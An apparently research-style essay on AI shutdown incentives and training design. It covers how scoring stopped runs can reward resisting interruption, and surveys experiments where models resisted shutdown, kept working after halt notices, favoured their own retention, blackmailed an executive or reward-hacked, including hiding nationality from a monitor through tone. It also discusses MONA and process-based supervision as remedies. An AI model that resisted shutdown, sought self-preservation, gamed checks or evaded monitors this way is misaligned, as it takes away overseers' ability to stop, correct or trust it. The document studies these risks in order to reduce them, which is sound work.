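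Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it comes to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, is not, though a small change to Sarsa fixes this. Q-learning estimates a situation's value from the best action available in it, even if an operator forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so forced actions lower its estimate and the agent learns to avoid the situation.

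In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, an interruption is a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. A stop that ends the episode with no reward is different, because even under Q-learning it would be a bad outcome for the agent. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which include the policy gradients used for language models, can easily be made safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four algorithms in a small grid world where a supervisor may freeze the agent unless it first disables an off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that ignores forced actions left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which keeps policy changes that earn more reward, learned to disable it. The test did not include policy gradients, but they also raise the reward that episodes actually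 earn, so they would probably learn to disable the switch too.

Ignoring interruptions has a drawback. In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky because they also ignored this interference with their actions.

Results from a third environment suggest that agents can learn concealment from being stopped. A supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

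### Scoring an interrupted run

Developers who stop a language model's run during training must decide how to score the unfinished run. Suppose half of an agent's runs are going well at the midpoint, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and half are going badly, with a 10 per cent chance. The agent can tell which is which from its test results. Completed runs score 0.5 on average, and the table gives the advantage in training of preventing a stop at this point. A negative number means training favours letting the stop happen, or even causing it.

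| Score for a stopped run | Run going well | Run going badly |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| None: the update leaves the run out, with a baseline of 0.5 from the other runs | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 for complying | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| The chance of success at the moment of the stop | 0 | 0 |

Scoring a stopped run as zero always favours preventing the stop. Leaving stopped runs out of training is neutral on average, because a good run's +0.4 and a bad run's −0.4 cancel, but an agent that can see how its work is going still learns to protect good runs and abandon bad ones. In a good run, carrying on usually scores above the baseline, so training strengthens whatever kept the run going. In a bad run, carrying on usually scores below the baseline, while being stopped carries no penalty. Longer episodes give the agent more time to find out which kind of run it is in.

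*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a simple example of the same bias. An agent can choose a safe option worth ½ or a risky one worth ⅓ on average. If operators interrupt the risky option whenever it turns out badly and then delete those episodes, the remaining risky episodes average ⅔. The agent then switches to the risky option, which causes more interruptions.

The average effect cancels only if the baseline is calculated from the runs that weren't stopped. Suppose operators stop four of eight attempts, and two of the other four succeed. Those four average 0.5, so their scores relative to that baseline add up to zero. If the baseline also counts the four stopped runs as zeros, it falls to 0.25, and the completed runs' relative scores add up to 1. Training then strengthens whatever the completed runs have in common, which might include disabling a shutdown script.

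Evidence on these rules comes from a milder kind of stop, a limit on how much a model may write. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training in which a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off some 40 per cent of answers at first, and each cut-off answer scored zero. Over the first 100 updates, the model improved mainly by getting cut off less often, while its accuracy on finished answers fell. When the developers instead excluded cut-off answers from both the update and the baseline, accuracy on finished answers rose, but so did the share of answers cut off, and overall accuracy fell.

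Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, saw a more extreme version with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They left unfinished answers out of both the policy's updates and the training of the network that supplies the baseline. Scores on completed answers improved, while the share of unfinished answers approached 100 per cent. They show that, with an accurate baseline, this procedure maximises the average reward on finished answers, so it gives the model no direct incentive to finish. The same arithmetic applies when an operator, rather than a length limit, stops the model.

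Rewarding an agent for complying with stop requests can also lead it to seek them. If an agent earns 1 for stopping on request and has only a 50 per cent chance of finishing a hard job, it does better by provoking a request at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains a related result proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under certain assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers what happens without shutdown will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button, and one that prefers what happens after shutdown will try to press the button itself. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, nevertheless considers making shutdown an AI's main goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, acknowledge that such a system might manipulate people into switching it off, but argue that this problem is not so serious.

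The scheme in the last row of the table removes both incentives by giving a stopped agent the reward it could have expected to earn. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility* summarises Orseau and Armstrong's idea in roughly these terms. For a language model, this would require an accurate forecast at every point where the agent might be stopped. If the true chance of success were 0.9 and the forecast were 0.7, preventing the stop would still be worth 0.2. A long job has more such points, and forecasts made early in it are likely to be less accurate.

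Some published training recipes already treat different kinds of stop differently. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes agents that write and run code over about 40 turns. Its recipe removes runs that fail because of a server fault before calculating the baseline, but gives a zero for timeouts the agent caused. The software cannot identify the cause of a fault with certainty, so an agent in a bad run could in principle gain by crashing the server and hiding its role. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) scores some early terminations −1, below the 0 for a valid attempt that fails. These stops come from crashes, time limits and malformed commands, so they give an agent little direct practice in accepting or resisting a person's request to stop.

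### Shutdown during a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known experiment on shutdown during a task. As Thorstad reports, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent.

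*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade's researchers suggested the behaviour may come partly from reinforcement learning on maths and coding. Such training rewards a model for getting past obstacles to finishing a task. That would fit the hypothesis about long episodes, but maths training can also consist of single replies.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind offer a different explanation in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

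| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates how common resistance was, because any action other than accepting the shutdown counted as non-compliance, including an attempt to save finished work. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. This happened in 33 per cent of its non-compliant runs without the advance instruction, and in 89 per cent of the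 smaller number of non-compliant runs with it.

The condition in which the request comes after the work is the most informative about episode length. An agent that values its own survival would have as much reason to resist after the last answer as before it, while an agent that wants only to finish would have no reason left. All three models complied every time. This is consistent with a reason to resist that ends with the task, but equally consistent with confusion about which instruction takes priority, because the two instructions no longer conflict once the work is done.

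In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, a critic replies that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what people mean by instrumental convergence, the tendency of many goals to require the same means. The critic argues that the risk would be about the same even if an AI had a new goal in each conversation and had to work out each time that staying on was useful. The critic expects more reinforcement learning on long tasks to strengthen this reasoning. A defender of the post answers, much as Christiano answered Soares, that people can control a model that takes its goal from the prompt, in this case by telling it to put shutdown first. The defender worries more about goals that carry over between contexts.

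Thorstad thinks the Palisade results give little support to fears of catastrophe, because the task involved no serious harm, the evidence comes from one task in one study, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. These points do limit what the results imply about catastrophe. But they don't explain why three of the most capable models resisted so often before anyone clarified the instructions, and users will often give agents unclear instructions.

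An unfinished task cannot explain every result. Another commenter points to Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which a model reads fictional emails revealing that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Most models still blackmailed the executive when they had no assigned goal and the emails described a replacement with the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

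### Other tests of stopping and replacement

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents would halt an ordinary job when asked. An agent checked the health of a server, usually with about four commands, and received a halt notice after the first or second. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 runs, issuing about 2.5 further commands on average. When the notice came in the output of a command, neither model mentioned it. That might be sensible, because agents should be wary of orders hidden in data. But when the notice came as a message in the conversation, both models acknowledged it every time and still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs.

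GPT-4o mini always withdrew when a notice at login told it not to start. The contrast with the models that never stopped suggests that stopping is harder once a task is under way, though the notices also differed in wording and placement. This contrast is poor evidence that long training episodes have an effect, because the models that never stopped date from a time when an episode was usually one reply. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback.

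*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) finds that even powerful models have trouble adapting when a user interrupts a long web task with a correction or a new goal. An agent that continues with the old plan may therefore lack the skill to work out what the interruption requires.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, removed the unfinished task. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a better-scoring one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. In more than 40 per cent of scenarios, 13 of the models favoured the system they were playing both times. The rate was 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2. The measure may reflect loyalty to an assigned role more than a wish to survive, since a model that argues for whichever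 side it represents would also score highly.

One comparison in that study comes close to testing the effect of training length. Two versions of Qwen3-30B share a base model, but one was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The reasoning version's rate was 33.2 per cent, against 76.6 for the other. If longer training made models hold to their positions, the reasoning version should have had the higher rate. However, switching off reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B produced a similar gap, raising its rate from 41.6 to 85.6 per cent. The difference could therefore come from thinking before answering rather than from training.

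None of these experiments varies the length of training episodes, so they do not show that longer episodes make agents harder to stop. The argument for an effect is based on the arithmetic of reward and on the small agents in Langlois and Everitt's grid worlds.

### Resistance that ends with the task

Part of MIRI's argument is that a coherent agent treats a restriction as one more obstacle, and this part applies even if the agent's aims end with its episode. Such an agent can have a reason to disable a shutdown script, keep computing power it still needs, or hide conduct that would lead a supervisor to intervene. The reason lasts as long as the job, even if the job takes a month. The damage can last longer than the aim, because a script that one agent disables on Monday will still be disabled when another agent starts work on Tuesday.

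Other parts of the argument hold only if the agent's goals outlast the episode. Unlike the agent in MIRI's warehouse example, an agent that cares only about today's parcels has no reason to resist retraining that begins tomorrow. It also has no reason to behave well in a test so that it keeps its current goal in deployment, or to refuse shutdown once it has finished.

The two kinds of resistance also call for different remedies. Developers can weaken the bounded kind by changing how they score stopped runs, and a clearer instruction removed it in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment. An agent with a lasting goal might follow the same instruction only while doing so served that goal, so its past compliance would be weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

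The distinction depends on jobs having an end. If someone asks an agent to keep a shop running with no end date, the work is never complete, so any stop interrupts it. An agent that had learned to resist interruption only until its task was done would resist it indefinitely on such a job.

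## Training methods that reward only near consequences

An agent can work on a job for weeks without being rewarded for how the job turns out. Its developers could score each action soon after the agent takes it and never let later events change the score. Training would then give the agent much less reason to protect the rest of its run. But someone other than the agent would have to judge which actions will help the job later.

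### Scoring each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent takes a step, such as writing a function or sending an email. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the job. Training then makes the step more or less likely according to that estimate plus any reward the step earns immediately.

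At step t of a job with n steps, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ

MONA looks for the action that maximises

Iₜ + Aₜ

where I is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. In the policy-gradient formula, MONA multiplies ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) by these two numbers alone, so the incentivized episode lasts one step however long the agent works.

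MONA changes the incentive to avoid being stopped. In the earlier 64-step job, disabling the shutdown script lost the agent 0.2 points but was still worthwhile because it made finishing more likely. MONA would not reward the better chance of finishing, so training would favour disabling the script only if the overseer rated it more than 0.2 points above leaving the script alone. Developers would also not have to decide how to score a stopped run, because every completed step would already have its score.

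MONA can still reward consistency. In the two-stage example, an overseer who sees which date format the first stage used can give the extra point to a second stage that matches it. This teaches the model to read its earlier work and stay consistent with it, although the first stage receives none of that reward. Rewarding a step for preparing for a later one is harder. In the payment job, copying the customer records breaks refunds later, so the overseer has to give the copying a low score before anybody has tried a refund.

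Chatbot training that scores one reply at a time was already close to MONA. A follow-up, *MONA: Three Month Later*, notes that such training also avoids rewarding schemes that span several steps. MONA would extend this approach to agents, with graders who look further ahead.

### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a series of steps that its designers would not want. In their main experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning and their method, MONA, used the same scores and differed only in whether later scores affected earlier steps.

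In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. This grade was worth up to 0.1, and the code's score up to 1. Thorough tests and trivial tests could therefore both earn the full 0.1. If the code then passed 60 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones, ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the thorough tests with 0.7 and the trivial ones with 1.1, while MONA would credit both with 0.1.

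Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents learned to write easy tests and poor code that passed them. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they think the prompt affected what it learned.

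In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agents scored almost perfectly, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality hardly ever caught them, because they had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of summaries, the same teacher's finances seemed sound when she was Welsh and doubtful when she was English. The MONA agents reached about 70 per cent accuracy, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

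In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality, perhaps because earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention it. The hidden signal therefore did not require pressure from the monitor.

Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, allowed longer runs. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. When only one step of reward counted, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more likely. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without cheating at some horizons.

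Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures for agents that used neural networks:

| Training | Cheats | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

Only the learned-approval result is new. Heath took the other figures from the original researchers' released data, although he also reran a simpler version of their experiment. For learned approval, he trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and rewarded the agent with the difference between their predictions.

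The lack of cheating in that run is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. The second classifier also needs known examples of cheating, whereas Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cheating that nobody can detect.

MONA can remove a trick as well as prevent its discovery. When the original researchers used it to train an agent that already blocked the camera, the agent stopped doing so. But longer reward spans do not always produce such schemes. In an auction experiment, the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to take turns winning for a penny. The bidders tried various ways of coordinating, then settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

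### Approval that depends on results

MONA loses its benefit if the overseer bases approval of a step on how it turns out. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through tone again, because the approval depended on the later outcome even though each update covered only one step.

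The safest overseer on their list asks whether a step would help the overseer finish the job personally. This is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better to ask how useful the step looks if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent then does. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole job and scores the step by the final reward is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. Relying on a forecast can also lead the overseer to reward a trick without understanding it. For example, if a prediction market supplied the approval, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward.

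Milestone rewards adopted for efficiency also depend on results, but earlier ones. Training can score the work before a milestone solely by that milestone's check, which keeps the incentivized episode short, but nobody has then judged whether the work will cause trouble later.

### Process-based supervision

The idea of judging work before its results are known is older than MONA. *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organisation that works on AI for reasoning, calls it supervising the process instead of the outcome. Before the James Webb Space Telescope had ever unfolded in space, engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, an AI that advises someone on iron supplements could earn separate scores for finding relevant studies, checking whether they were randomised trials, and judging their risk of bias, all without waiting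 to see whether the person's health changes.

"Process supervision" can also mean something weaker. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses the term for feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning, and reports better performance than with feedback on the final result. Such feedback does not shorten the incentivized episode if the training algorithm adds later scores to earlier ones. Farquhar and colleagues' ordinary agents had a score for every step and cheated anyway. The source of a score and the span it covers are separate choices:

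| Source of the score | Later scores count too | Each step's own score only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual results | Ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without milestones | Milestones scored alone |
| Judgement in advance | Step-by-step grading with ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a method similar to MONA in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, based on discussions with Holden Karnofsky. The AI thinks in isolation, without live internet access, then proposes a step in the outside world. Auditors pause a small share of these proposals and judge how good they look before anyone carries them out. Training then adjusts only the thinking the AI has done since its previous step.

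The AI could think for five hours before making a proposal, so the incentivized episode might be much longer than a single action, but it ends before the proposal affects the outside world. This training rewards the AI for sticking to a line of thought for that long. It rewards consistency between proposals only to the extent that the auditors check that each proposal fits the earlier work.

### Separately rewarded instances

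Carlsmith gives an example of how near-term rewards could serve a long project. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. They ask for advice from an AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion. If they can recognise good suggestions, the AI's best strategy is to give good ones. Carlsmith thinks such an AI may be better understood as a succession of distinct agents than as one agent that lasts the whole year.

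Developers could separate the parts of a project by giving each one to a fresh instance and scoring that instance on its part alone. In the payment job, one instance might write a specification and another the refund code. A reviewer would score the refund code on how well it fits the specification, before anyone tested the finished shop. The reviewer could also score the specification in advance, so the instance that wrote it would not need a reward that arrived weeks later.

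In this arrangement, the specification keeps the project consistent, and each instance earns its reward by following it. Training gives an instance no reason to make the next one's work easier unless the reviewer asks for that. Scoring all the instances on the finished shop would lengthen the incentivized episode again. Ought places the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services between the two, because each service has a defined role but learns from its own results.

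Separate steps can also work against each other. In the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a commenter compares MONA to economic models in which each generation pursues its own interests and may try to limit what the next can do. The researchers hope the overseer will prevent most such conflicts but accept that a bad enough overseer might not.

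### What the overseer has to foresee

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that training with MONA could produce a similar move, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. They accept this limitation because overseers can't tell whether a strategy they don't understand is brilliant or harmful.

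Byrnes expects a far greater loss of capability, perhaps so great that a powerful AI trained this way could do nothing significant. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its bolts. To reward this proposal properly, an auditor would have to pick it out from perhaps a million similar ones that do not help the design, which could take nearly as much work as designing the aeroplane.

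Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge. If the AI asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of a rule, the auditor cannot tell whether the AI already knows the answer. Training therefore rewards requests that look informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones the AI needs.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of MONA, replies to a related worry with the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page. But the overseer sees the agent's history and can approve going back at the next step, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. He also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each click. His reply answers the objection better for everyday errors than for aeroplane design, where a mistake might stay hidden for months.

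Judging a step can also be easier than thinking of it, so an agent can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the value the expert would go on to achieve after the step. If approval instead reflects the best possible policy, the agent matches that policy. But when the reward is flawed, the best policy for earning it may include blocking the camera, so approval based on perfect foresight about reward would not make the agent safe.

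The size of a step matters too, because MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. Some agents in the coding experiment wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test, and a penalty on long code removed the reward advantage of doing so. Smaller steps are easier to check for tricks like this, but they make the plan depend more on the overseer's foresight.

Developers can compromise by counting actual rewards for the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. Farquhar and colleagues expect a longer horizon to make the agent more capable and give it more opportunity to cheat, though this isn't guaranteed. In one small example, an agent earns 91 points when it looks one step ahead and −91 when it looks two steps ahead.

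### Long-term goals from short rewards

Far-sighted approval might also give an agent the lasting goals that short reward spans are supposed to prevent. Byrnes points out that an AI can score well by predicting what its auditors will think, and that their opinions depend partly on what will happen. The AI's expectations about the future will therefore be linked to its reward, and it may come to care about that future.

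Training would penalise the AI for giving up approval now to get a better result later. But wanting the project to succeed will usually help the AI propose steps that auditors like, so training would strengthen that desire. The conflict between winning approval and making the project succeed might appear only in an unfamiliar situation, when it is too late to correct the AI. An AI that wants the project to succeed would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

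Carlsmith thinks similar training, in which developers score short episodes on long-term forecasts, could produce beyond-episode goals. He also considers an AI that only wants approval for its next step quite a bit safer than one with a long-term goal. These views are compatible because the method could be safe when it works but still be likely to go wrong.

Karnofsky replies that this kind of failure seems noticeably less likely than the one MONA addresses, where training directly reinforces the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent might still reason about its own situation and use one step to commit its later steps to a goal, although its reward gives it no incentive to do so. *MONA: Three Month Later* adds that the method does not directly address goals that generalise badly, but might help by discouraging hidden reasoning that would make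 a model harder to control.

### Why developers reward outcomes

Companies have a reason to prefer outcome rewards, since agents trained with MONA will usually score lower on whatever the companies measure. The efficiency argument for scoring each step has also weakened. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from scores for each step, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task. Because of those factors, a developer training on very long tasks could still need much more data to learn from outcomes.

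Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when Shah saw little serious reward hacking. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes deliberate, multi-step cheating by models available to hundreds of millions of people, which weakens that reason for waiting. When asked why companies had not already adopted the method if it worked, Shah declined to speculate, but said he could suggest improvements to even the most competent leading laboratory.

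Ought expects strong pressure to train on outcomes, even in systems whose parts are at first judged separately. The company in the payment example might find that fewer payments fail when it trains every instance on tests of the finished shop. It could then adopt that training and lengthen each instance's incentivized episode without intending to. Ought hopes that trouble with early advanced systems would persuade people to switch back to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided somebody had already worked out how to make those systems competitive.

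Carlsmith thinks that AIs without long-term goals could do much safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments. But he thinks people might well train AIs to have long-term goals anyway, because they want results like a company's profit a year from now.
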